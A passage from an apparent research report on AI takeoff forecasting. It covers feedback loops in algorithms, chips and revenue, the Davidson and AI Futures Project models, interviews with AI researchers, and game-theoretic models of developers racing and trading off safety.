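Almost all this evidence concerns tasks whose answers are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capability to improve algorithms from the broad capability to do all kinds of economically useful work. The feedback loop requires only the narrow capability. AI could therefore keep getting better at AI research while improving slowly at medicine, management or scientific work that depends on physical experiments. This possibility is a more specific version of Chalmers's correlation obstacles.

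Suppose algorithmic progress is accelerating, with each doubling of efficiency taking 20% less time than the one before. Broad capability accelerates too only if its gain from each doubling shrinks by less than 20% each time. If the gain halves each time, from 10 points to 5 to 2.5 and so on, broad capability never rises by more than 20 points in total, however fast the algorithms improve. The gains might shrink because broad tasks need data that AI companies don't have and can't generate on their own computers.

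The measured accelerations are partly consistent with this. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers had trained models specifically for these subjects, where computers can check the answers. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 test, showed no acceleration. That test also requires writing code, but it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, so the difference may be due more to these conditions than to the subject. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect.

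METR's finding that the pace doubled has the same limitation, since it covers well-specified tasks. A doubling on such tasks could still be enough for the feedback loop if AI research consists mostly of them. But a takeoff requires AI far beyond human level in general, and the doubling would show much less about how soon that will happen.

AI may also improve only some parts of AI research. Suppose AI can optimise a process that uses half the compute needed to train a model, but not the rest. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates while AI improves the parts it is good at, then slows once the remaining parts dominate. For example, if the low-level programs that run on the chips already achieve half the theoretical maximum speed, AI can at most double their speed. For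 a year, the data from such a spurt could look exactly like the start of a self-sustaining acceleration.

But narrow progress may spread. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that is good only at raising scores on AI benchmarks but discovers a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. Such models could then learn many other jobs from the limited data available, and the narrow acceleration would quickly become broad. The NanoGPT result suggests that the agents of mid-2026 were better at finding small optimisations than at making discoveries of that size. Chan and colleagues note that if AI becomes superhuman in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it is superhuman in general, society will have more time to respond. During that time, though, AI would already be far better than people at breaking into computer systems.

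## Takeoff forecasts that add chips and money

The 2026 estimate that AI's feedback was too weak to sustain an acceleration included only improvements in algorithms. But companies also spend revenue from AI on more chips, and AI may help engineers design better chips and produce them faster. These feedback loops are slower than the software loop but add to it, so a forecast that leaves them out may underestimate how long progress can keep accelerating.

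### Better chips, more chips and more money

Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), according to whether AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. A software intelligence explosion uses only the first loop, an "AI-technology" explosion adds better chips, and a "full-stack" explosion also adds more factories to make them. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power much more than a full-stack one, because a software explosion could happen inside one company using chips it already owns, while a full-stack explosion would involve industries in many countries.

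The loop through chip technology has the best record of returns. On Bloom's figures, each doubling of research effort produced about five doublings of chip performance, while most estimates for AI software lie between one and two. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods. But each cycle of this loop takes a long time, because a better chip is of no use until a factory has made it in large numbers.

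Money can feed back into AI through a single company or through the whole economy. In the company's loop, a better model brings in more revenue, which pays for the chips and data to build a still better one. Cunningham and colleagues consider this loop obviously active already. In the economy's loop, AI raises total output, and some of the extra output goes into compute. The world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. Some of that growth isn't feedback, because investors also pay for chips that current revenue could not cover.

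Economists disagree about how strong the wider loop could become. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years, while others think world output could grow by more than 30% a year. If Acemoglu is right, the economy will contribute almost nothing to a takeoff. In Potlogea and Ho's own model, GATE, which combines AI development with the rest of the economy, growth surges more easily than they had expected and justifies much larger investments.

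A company's revenue can grow quickly even if the economy doesn't, but only for a while. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion, growing roughly fourfold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. The paper acknowledges that this extrapolation is somewhat silly, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off. Long before 2031, AI companies would have to take a large share of what people spend on everything else, or AI would have to make the whole economy grow much faster.

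### How weak loops can accelerate together

The software-only model can show what extra chips do. Suppose its returns are so weak that each doubling of software quality takes 20% longer than the last, and that $\lambda$, which measures how much extra researchers help, is 0.6. With a fixed stock of chips, progress fades. Now let the number of chips double every seven months, so that the developer can run more and more AI researchers. If $g_A$ is the growth rate of software quality and $g_H$ that of the stock of chips, progress settles at

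$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta-\lambda}\,g_H = \frac{0.6}{0.263}\,g_H \approx 2.3\,g_H$$

or one software doubling about every three months. The extra researchers exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so growth is exponential. It accelerates only if the growth in chips accelerates too. That could happen if better software earned more money for chips or helped engineers design better ones. Two loops that would each fade alone could then keep each other going.

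Cunningham and colleagues give a general condition for this, based on the combined strength of three feedback loops. A loop's strength is the percentage of further progress that each 1% of progress leads to. In the software loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI contributes to research that improves the algorithms. In the second loop, more capable AI brings in revenue, which buys training compute and data that make AI more capable. In the third, revenue pays for experiments and for running AI researchers, which improves the algorithms. If the three strengths add up to more than 1, progress keeps accelerating without any growth in human labour or outside money. Compute still grows in this case, but only because AI revenue funds it.

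The third loop exists only if the other two mechanisms both work, since it needs AI sales to bring in money and research to turn that money into better algorithms. This table uses invented numbers to show how much that can matter.

| Loops at work | Combined strength | Steady growth, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | 0.5 | 2 times as fast |
| Revenue spent on training compute and data only | 0.4 | 1.7 times as fast |
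| Both of these | 0.9 | 10 times as fast |
| Both, with revenue also spent on research compute (0.2) | 1.1 | keeps accelerating |

Cunningham and colleagues left the money loops out of their calibration, mainly for simplicity and because the larger economic loops would be slower. They also note that including the money loops would require estimating five more elasticities.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) calibrate a model of the whole economy. AI workers do some of the tasks in every sector, including research on software and chips, and the economy reinvests part of its output in compute. Whether growth becomes explosive depends on labour's present share of income, how quickly returns diminish in each field of technology, and the share of tasks that AI performs. If that share is the same in every sector, growth becomes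 explosive above 13%. Automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate.

Crossing the threshold does not guarantee a rapid takeoff, because output just above it could take many decades to go to infinity. In a simulation that combines full automation of software research with 5% automation everywhere else, output goes to infinity in less than six years. A real economy would not reach infinity, but most of the growth in such a model comes near the end, so the simulation describes a rapid takeoff if its assumptions hold for most of that time.

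The most important assumption is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Davidson and colleagues set at exactly 1, so that human tasks never put a ceiling on output. In an economy that consists only of such tasks, with AI doing 13% of them, a thousandfold increase in AI labour would raise output by a factor of $1000^{0.13}$, or about 2.5, and output would keep rising as AI labour grew. But if every product needed the tasks in fixed proportions, unlimited AI labour could raise output by at most about 15%, by freeing the people who used to do the automated tasks to do the others.

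In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) considers the second case closer to the truth. A chain is as strong as its weakest link, so growth will speed up only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the tasks that hold it back. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, for example, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones adds that although weak links delay the benefits, they could bring the dangers forward, because someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one link.

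Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks are important, and that a large stock of AI workers would become less and less useful if the list of tasks they can do stayed the same. They reply that the list will expand, and that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. This is a fair answer, but it makes the low threshold of 13% much less relevant, because the outcome then depends on the speed of automation, which the model takes as given. Anthropic's figures for 2026 suggest that automation has been fast within AI companies, but they are little evidence of how fast it will be in chip factories, power stations or on building sites.

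*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that if organisations share improvements, the field can become self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. If three companies each have a loop of strength 0.5, and each also gains 0.3% from every 1% of progress at either of the others, the combined strength is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3, or 1.1. Secrecy would therefore slow the field in this case, although it might help the company that kept the secret.

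### The compute-centric model of 2023

Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023, usually called the Full Takeoff Model, was the first detailed forecast to combine these loops. Its central quantity is effective compute, the compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The model divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, and AI can do more of them as effective compute rises.

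Partial automation speeds up research long before AI can do everything. AI systems do the tasks they have mastered, and how much they do depends on the compute available to run them. Research effort combines their work, the work people still do and the compute used for experiments. An equation like the one in the software-only model, in which ideas get harder to find, determines how much this effort improves software. Better software raises effective compute, and AI masters more tasks.

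The model takes two forecasts as inputs. The first is the effective compute required to automate all the tasks. Davidson based this estimate on comparisons with the human brain, as Ajeya Cotra did in an influential 2020 report. The second is how much less compute would be enough to automate 20% of the tasks. The requirement for full automation mostly determines when advanced AI arrives, while the gap between 20% and 100% mostly determines how long the takeoff lasts. If the gap is ten-thousandfold and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the takeoff lasts four years. If partial automation raises average growth to a hundredfold a year, it lasts two.

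With Davidson's settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and AI Futures Project forecasters report that with newer data the same model gives median arrival dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, which sets its compute requirement in a similar way, gives 2034. Neither model was meant to be reliable after AI has automated all AI research, so neither is strong evidence about the later part of a takeoff.

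### Coding, research taste and what follows

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of rapid takeoff. The takeoff forecast behind the scenario was simple. The group listed milestones, estimated how long human researchers alone would need to get from each to the next, and divided those times by the speed-up it expected from AI. The first milestone was a "superhuman coder", an AI as productive as a company's whole programming staff would be if every programmer were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. Speed and copying were part of the milestone's definition, not results of the model.

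In December 2025, the group replaced this with a single model that covers both arrival and takeoff. It has three stages.

The first ends when AI can replace all the programmers at a leading company, a milestone called the Automated Coder. To date it, the forecasters extend METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. They adjust the trend for slower growth in compute and staff, and for the help AI gives to research. They also expect task length to grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would score infinity on this measure. With the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, a purely exponential trend delays the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

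In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the ability to choose research directions, pick good experiments and learn from the results. The stage ends when an AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher, which makes human researchers unnecessary. Automated coding speeds up this stage, but only until the company runs short of compute for experiments. The stage is also shorter if AI already has good taste when it masters coding.

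The third stage runs from there to superintelligence, and whether it is rapid usually depends on taste. By then, extra coders contribute little because there are not enough chips to run the experiments they could write. Better taste still helps because it gets more out of each experiment, but ideas also get harder to find. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh this, each doubling in the speed of research takes less time than the one before, even with no further growth in compute or coding. The forecasters call this a "taste-only singularity".

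In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% of simulations they shorten at least as quickly as in the *AI 2027* model, where each took about 70% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings take 13 months at the *AI 2027* rate but nearly nine years in the median case. Takeoffs in the new model are faster than this calculation implies because the company's compute keeps growing. Some simulated takeoffs last only months, while in other simulations progress stalls until more compute arrives.

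Of these models, this one comes closest to Chalmers's idea of smarter designers, because it treats the quality of research separately from the quantity. It also needs an estimate of how much better the next designer will be, which was Chalmers's question. The forecasters based their estimate on how quickly AI has moved through the range of human performance on various tests, and on how much more a top researcher gets out of an experiment than a median one. Both measurements lie within the human range, and the model assumes that research taste keeps improving in a similar way beyond it. This assumption is the model's version of the proportionality thesis, and the evidence for it covers about as narrow a range as Chalmers's comparison with Turing.

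### How long the takeoff would take

Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, published the model's results and a personal forecast that allows for what the model leaves out. Takeoff here means the period from the Automated Coder to superintelligence.

| Length of takeoff | Model, with Lifland's parameters | Lifland's overall forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

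Most of the difference in the bottom row comes from chips and money. The model takes growth in the leading company's compute from a forecast that the user enters. In the model, AI does not speed up chip design, chip production or the economy, so these feedback loops cannot sustain a software takeoff that is fading. Lifland raised the probability because he thought the loops would often do so within three years. He also raised it to account for a shift towards kinds of research that need fewer experiments. The 60% therefore depends a good deal on judgement about loops that nobody on the project had modelled.

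Superintelligence also means less here than it did for Bostrom. In the model, a superintelligent AI exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional. That is far beyond human level, but far short of a mind greater than all living people combined. Even if AI reached the first level in three years, as forecast, reaching the second could still take much longer.

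In the model, parameters that make AI arrive early also tend to make the takeoff fast. Among simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% have doublings that shorten faster than in *AI 2027*, about twice the share among all simulations. Kokotajlo doubted this pattern because, if AI arrives late, developers will have accumulated enormous amounts of compute by then, which could make the takeoff extremely fast. He also trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on dates, and expected little evidence about takeoff during 2026.

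The new model put the median date of the superhuman coder about five years later than the simpler of the old model's two versions. About two of those years came from assuming that AI would have less effect on research before that milestone. The old dating model had mistakenly left out diminishing returns, so an AI that doubled research productivity would have doubled the pace of software progress indefinitely. Thorstad accused supporters of an intelligence explosion of the same error. Accounting for experiment compute, which the old model ignored, added roughly another year. The forecasters deserve credit for publishing these corrections, but the median moved by five years mainly because they improved the equations, so the model's exact dates do not warrant much confidence.

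### The revisions of 2026

The forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. One reason was a new version of METR's measurements.

Later in the year, the forecasters stopped relying on task length alone, because nobody knows what length corresponds to replacing every programmer. They added estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the speedup estimate, Kokotajlo supposed that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that the milestone would come at 20 times normal speed. The extra speed then has to rise from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The starting figure and the doubling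 time came partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff. These surveys have weaknesses, though a constant exaggeration would distort the doubling time less than the starting figure.

The revenue estimate can also be used to make a rough estimate of the money loop's strength. The leading AI company's revenue rose about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points, so 15 points correspond to roughly ten times the effective compute, and revenue grew roughly in proportion to effective compute. If companies spent all their revenue on training compute, this loop alone would have a strength close to 1. That figure is surely too high, because revenue also rose as companies used more chips to serve customers and as customers found new uses for the models. But it suggests that the money loop is not negligible.

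Some revisions to the takeoff itself made it slower and others made it faster. The forecasters added the time needed to train each new system, which lengthened takeoffs and made very short ones less likely. Based on new tests of research taste, Lifland expected taste to improve somewhat faster. A third forecaster allowed a 25% chance that hidden steps would prevent any takeoff shorter than six months. To represent the automation of chip production, this forecaster also added the hardware loop by hand, capping the length of many simulated takeoffs at two, five or ten years. The group said its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they do not allow for governments slowing it down.

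The arrival dates became only slightly earlier in this round, but the forecasters were somewhat more confident in them. Kokotajlo got basically the same date for the Automated Coder from task length, revenue and the speed-up of programmers, although he had guessed the inputs before anybody calculated the results. The third forecaster thought the model's forecast was too confident, and lowered the probability that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

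Evidence that AI already speeds up programmers, such as the surveys of Anthropic's staff, is most directly relevant to the arrival date. It is relevant to takeoff speed only to the extent that the same feedback continues after people stop contributing, when compute for experiments may matter more and human judgement less. The forecasters estimated in the middle of the year that AI was progressing at 70 to 90% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, which gives some independent support for the earlier dates.

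### What the forecasts assume

The models represent the mechanisms of takeoff in very different ways.

| Model | Intelligence | Speed and copies | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's model of 2023 | Share of tasks AI can do; the compute needed for each share is assumed | Combined into the amount of AI labour, which depends on compute | Not represented |
| Davidson and colleagues' growth model | Share of tasks AI can do, which is assumed | Combined into a stock of AI workers, which grows through investment | Not represented |
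| *AI 2027* takeoff forecast | A series of milestones, with assumed speed-ups | 30 copies at 30 times human speed, by definition | In the scenario's story, not in the equations |
| AI Futures Model | Research taste; its rate of improvement comes from data within the human range | Combined into the amount of coding labour | One leading company; its compute is assumed |

None of the three full models distinguishes one researcher who thinks twice as fast from two researchers working side by side, although the difference can be large when each step depends on the last. The equations also omit rivalry. It may influence how much companies spend, which the forecasters set or derive from output, but no company in these models reacts to another. Kokotajlo no longer expected any company to have as large a lead as OpenBrain, the fictional leader in *AI 2027*. The scenario also had China bring its AI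 companies together and give them priority for compute by mid-2026, which the forecasters later conceded did not seem to have happened.

A more technical objection is that equations without a generation time make singular growth look too easy. Ord raises it against earlier work by Kokotajlo and Lifland as well as the economists' models. The decision to include training time in 2026 partly answers the objection. The objection is weaker against the 60% forecast, since a takeoff within three years does not have to be singular. But it applies strongly to a simulated economy that becomes infinite within six years, because that economy would need new chips and factories ever more quickly as the date approached.

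### What AI researchers expected

Most of the uncertain parameters in these models are the guesses of a few forecasters. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, to find out how others in the field saw the same questions. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the other five came from industry and nonprofit organisations.

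Twenty of the 25 researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement. Seventeen described the same path as the AI Futures Model, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then takes over research. Fifteen distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder. One of them, a forecaster, called this harder skill "research taste". The model's second stage therefore reflects a distinction that many researchers make.

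The interviewees agreed less about what happens next. Sixteen interviewees mentioned constraints that could limit an explosion or change its course. The most common was compute, which came up in 11 interviews, while data came up in five. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Some people at the companies said academics had not seen from the inside how often earlier objections turned out to be wrong. Sceptics said companies have reason to exaggerate because they need investors.

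The interviews are more useful for the participants' reasons than for the percentages, which don't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who agreed were probably more interested in the subject than those who did not. Many of the 25 were found through papers on self-improvement, related workshops and a training programme in AI safety. Only one author identified the themes, and an AI model sorted the participants' positions on several questions. The interviews also took place before the measurements of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

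One of those reasons concerns the choice between the software loop and the money loop. In ten interviews, participants pointed out that a company with too few chips must either serve customers or speed up its own research. One estimated that $100,000 worth of compute might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries, in which case the company should keep its best model to itself. Twelve mentioned the advantage of not helping competitors. But in ten interviews, participants noted that companies depend on revenue and investors. A startup founder thought people overestimated the chance of secrecy, because the companies have to raise billions of dollars every year and show that their revenue is growing.

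## What rivalry changes: the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

In the takeoff forecasts, no company reacts to its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how developers respond to one another, to estimate how much safety they would give up to finish first. It leaves out how AI improves.

### Teams, safety and the rule for winning

In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability $c$, its skill at building AI, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to $\mu$. Each team then chooses a safety level $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

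The larger $\mu$ is, the more skill counts compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. This seldom changes who wins if $\mu$ is 10, but if $\mu$ is 0.5, the least capable team can beat the most capable one by dropping every precaution while the other keeps them all.

A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anybody causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the payoff is $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins when $e = 0$, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when $e = 1$. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

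They then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. It depends on what the teams know, and the simplest case is the one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose every team has the same safety level $s$ and one of them lowers its own by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth $se$. But the team would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in those cases the cut adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

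$$\frac{\varepsilon s e}{\mu} = \frac{\varepsilon}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If that comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution.

The table gives the winner's safety level in all three cases, where $x$ is the winner's capability and $\Delta$ is its capability lead over the second-best team.

| What each team knows | Safety level of the winner, up to a maximum of 1 |
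|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | $\mu/(en)$ |
| Its own capability | $x/(en-e+1)$ |
| Everybody's capability | $\Delta/e$ |

In the bottom row, the runner-up could overtake the leader by taking more risks, but beyond some level of risk it would do better to let the leader win safely than to win with such a dangerous AI. The leader therefore lowers its own safety just far enough that the runner-up would have to take that much risk to overtake it.

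### A race between two teams

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and $\mu$ is 2. The next table gives the risk of disaster in two particular races and the average over all possible races.

| What each team knows | Capabilities 1.5 and 1.2 | Capabilities 1.8 and 0.4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 25% | 10% | 33% |
| Everybody's capability | 70% | 0% | 42% |

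Teams that know neither side's capability take every precaution here. Each expects to win half the time, so lowering safety by one percentage point would add half a point to its chance of winning and half a point to its chance of causing a disaster. In the first race, the more capable team chooses a safety level of 0.75 when each team knows only its own capability. When both capabilities are public, it can go no higher than 0.3, because the other team could drop all its precautions and score 1.2. In the second race, the leader is so far ahead that it can take every precaution when both capabilities are public. Information therefore makes some races safer, even though it raises the average risk.

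If $\mu$ is 1 instead of 2, even teams that know nothing cut their safety to 0.5. Because both make the same cut, each still wins half the time, but half of all races now end in disaster. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had kept every precaution. A team that returned to full safety alone would win only one race in eight, and its expected payoff would fall to 0.125. An agreement could make both teams better off, but each would have to trust the other to keep it.

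### Why more information can raise the danger

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, because it will probably lose anyway and the risk matters only if it wins. The winner therefore takes large risks only when all the teams are weak, which becomes very unlikely as $\mu$ rises. When capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever another team is close behind, which can happen just as easily when both are strong. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and $\mu$ at 10, the risk of disaster is about 1% if capabilities are private and 10% if they are public.

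Private knowledge of capabilities can be riskier than public knowledge. With an enmity of 0.5 and $\mu$ at 1, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when all capabilities are public. There is still no risk when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues found that this complete ignorance was never more dangerous than the alternatives. In 2013 they thought it was close to the real situation, since developers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers can now test one another's released models, which brings them closer to the public case, although they know less about what their rivals have not released. Secrecy would not necessarily help, because it also makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs, as Armstrong and colleagues note.

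More competitors usually mean more danger. With an enmity of 1 and $\mu$ at 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0% to 60% when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and from 42% to 67% when every team knows every team's capability. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because a larger field is more likely to include a strong team that doesn't need to take risks. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and $\mu$ at 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

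These percentages come from a deliberately simple model and are not estimates of real risk. The model's most doubtful assumption is that every team knows exactly how dangerous each safety level is. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) had earlier pointed out that the countries with the most optimistic or careless view of the risks would be more likely to take the lead. So if developers disagree about the danger, the winner tends to be one who underestimates it.

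### Later models of the race

Teams in the 2013 model choose only how careful to be, and they can't stay out of the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) lets firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, so competition also affects when AI arrives. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. AI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

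Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size. Below it, a firm can expect to benefit from reaching human-level AI. Above it, firms race even though they expect success to do them more harm than good, because a firm that drops out is still exposed to a disaster caused by someone else. Giving each firm more resources always brings AI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical size. A policy such as limiting firms' resources could therefore make one race safer and another more dangerous, which qualifies the earlier result. They think that mergers, limits on resources, ways for firms to commit themselves, or a cautious public competitor could help in some circumstances.

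In the standard theory of investment, an investor who can choose when to invest should often delay if the outcome is very uncertain. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan tries to explain why the United States and China have accelerated AI development anyway, even though both acknowledge that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan models their rivalry as a game of preemption, in which waiting gives the rival a chance to move first. The value of waiting for better information therefore depends on whether the rival waits too.

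### Whether lost caution makes takeoff faster

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be extremely powerful, which gives the teams a strong reason to win, and derive how much caution the teams give up as a result. One can read a higher score in the model as an earlier finishing date, but the model ends when a team finishes, so it cannot show that AI improves faster after that. Rivalry affects the speed of takeoff only if it changes something in the feedback loop.

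Rivalry can speed up AI progress by attracting money for chips beyond what AI revenue would provide. It can also lead a company to shorten its tests or use a new model for research before testing it. The faster research goes, the larger the share of development time this saves, as with the six-month tests added to Chalmers's example. If AI has cut the research for a new model to 0.6 months, while training takes three months and testing two, a company that starts using the model for research straight after training shortens the generation from 5.6 months to 3.6.

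Supervision may suffer in the same way. Shulman and Armstrong observed that giving AI systems more computing power would let them think much faster or run in many more copies. Either would speed up research but make it impossible for people to supervise it in detail. Competition gives a company a reason to accept less supervision. But skipping checks does not always save time, since a mistake that a test would have caught may spoil the next training run.

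Competition also slows progress in some ways, because rival companies keep secrets, make the same discoveries separately and divide the available chips. The software-only model gives a rough estimate of the effect of dividing the chips. With Davidson and Houlden's value of 0.6 for $\lambda$, which measures how much extra research labour helps, a company with a quarter of the chips progresses at about 44% of the pace of a single project that has them all. If four equal companies shared nothing, rivalry would have to quadruple the total stock of chips for each to match the single project.

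This seems to contradict the finding that more firms bring AI sooner. The results differ because Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues count the resources that firms move from safety to speed, which the calculation for four companies leaves out. The effect of that shift may be small. In the numerical model from the opening section, a developer gives 50% of its compute to capability research and 5% to safety research. Moving all the safety compute to capability research would raise the pace by about 6% with the same $\lambda$, far less than the developer loses by having a quarter of the chips. Cutting testing time could speed up development more. Whether splitting up the industry speeds takeoff therefore depends mostly on how much extra money rivalry attracts and how much time the companies save by testing less.

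### A model with both rivalry and feedback

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* cites the race model and tries to connect competition with the feedback loop of self-improvement. It represents extra competitive effort as a multiplier on the pace of research. As in the software-only model, extra effort makes AI improve faster but does not affect whether the improvement is self-amplifying. To affect that, rivalry would have to change something else, such as how much each improvement helps the next or how much developers learn from one another.

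The time an improvement takes to help build the next system also matters. However much effort developers add, a gain cannot grow by more than a certain factor in each cycle. If that factor is 1.5, the gain can grow at most 2.25-fold a year with a six-month cycle, or about fivefold with a three-month cycle. This is the best argument that rivalry could speed up a takeoff by shortening tests, since past a certain point money alone would not have this effect.

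The paper simulates three forms of competition, each with three developers or blocs. The table compares them with a single developer. "Delay" is the time before an improvement makes further research more productive.

| Arrangement | Research effort | Delay | Years to human-level AI | Years from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 1.0 | 6 months | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Closed companies | 1.0 | 3.6 months | 10.4 | 6.1 |
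| Open exchange of results | 0.8 | 6 months | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 12 months | 9.0 | 4.5 |

In the simulation, global competition reaches human-level AI first, but open exchange has the shortest takeoff. Developers under open exchange put in a third less effort, which they make up for by sharing improvements. This partly supports the view that the secrecy that comes with rivalry can slow development more than the extra effort speeds it up.

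However, all the numbers are illustrative. Effort, sharing and delay also change together from row to row, so the table cannot show the effect of rivalry alone. The model takes as inputs how hard developers compete and how careful they are. The race model explains those choices, but it leaves out the feedback included here.

### What a lead is worth if progress accelerates

An expected intelligence explosion can in turn make rivalry fiercer by making a lead more valuable. Suppose one developer is four months ahead of another, and each developer's progress becomes ten times as fast when its AI reaches a certain level. In the four months before the follower reaches that level, the leader makes as much progress as it would have in 40 months at the old pace. After that, both are equally fast and the follower is still four months behind, but the gap in capability is ten times as large as before.

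If software improves threefold a year at the old pace, a four-month lead makes the leader's software about 1.4 times as efficient as the follower's. A lead equal to 40 months of progress at that pace makes it 39 times as efficient. If the leader later reaches a ceiling, the follower can reach the same ceiling four months afterwards, so the advantage need not last. Its importance depends on whether the leader can use it to do something irreversible before the follower catches up.

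Shulman and Armstrong feared that an intelligence explosion could give one country a decisive military advantage. They thought a one-generation lead in technology was unlikely to be enough, but that a country that started an intelligence explosion a few months before its rivals might get many generations ahead. It would then be much more likely to be able to disarm them safely, even if they had nuclear weapons.

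Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, are less convinced. They argue that AI may not improve suddenly, that rivals could steal the leader's systems, and that countries could probably protect enough of their nuclear weapons to retaliate. An advantage worth 40 months of software progress might produce many new weapon designs, but a country would still need factories and time to build the weapons. Cyberattacks would need much less manufacturing, so a short lead might matter most there.

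### What followers can copy

The four-month example assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. But followers do learn, from published research, from using released models, from the people they hire and sometimes through theft. Suppose a follower can reproduce each of the leader's advances within three months. The lead then cannot exceed three months, but at ten times the old pace, that is still equivalent to 30 months of progress before the acceleration. To keep the gap as small as it was before, the follower would have to copy each advance within about 12 days.

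Reproducing a new training method would usually take much longer than that, because the follower has to do its own training run. Copying a finished model could be quick enough, since a model is a set of files. Wildeford and Delaney thought that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, given the security of the time, and that theft could keep it competitive even if its own developers fell behind. But a follower that stole a model would still need chips to run it. With the same model and a tenth of the leader's compute, it would progress at about a quarter of the leader's pace if $\lambda$ is 0.6, and it would fall behind again unless it kept stealing models.

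Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in AI and described the years from 2022 to 2025 as a period of digestible progress in which no country pulled far ahead. This suggests that the gap between leaders and followers can stay small when the leaders sell access to most of what they build. It is weaker evidence about a takeoff in which the leader keeps its best models for its own research, because followers could then learn much less from them.

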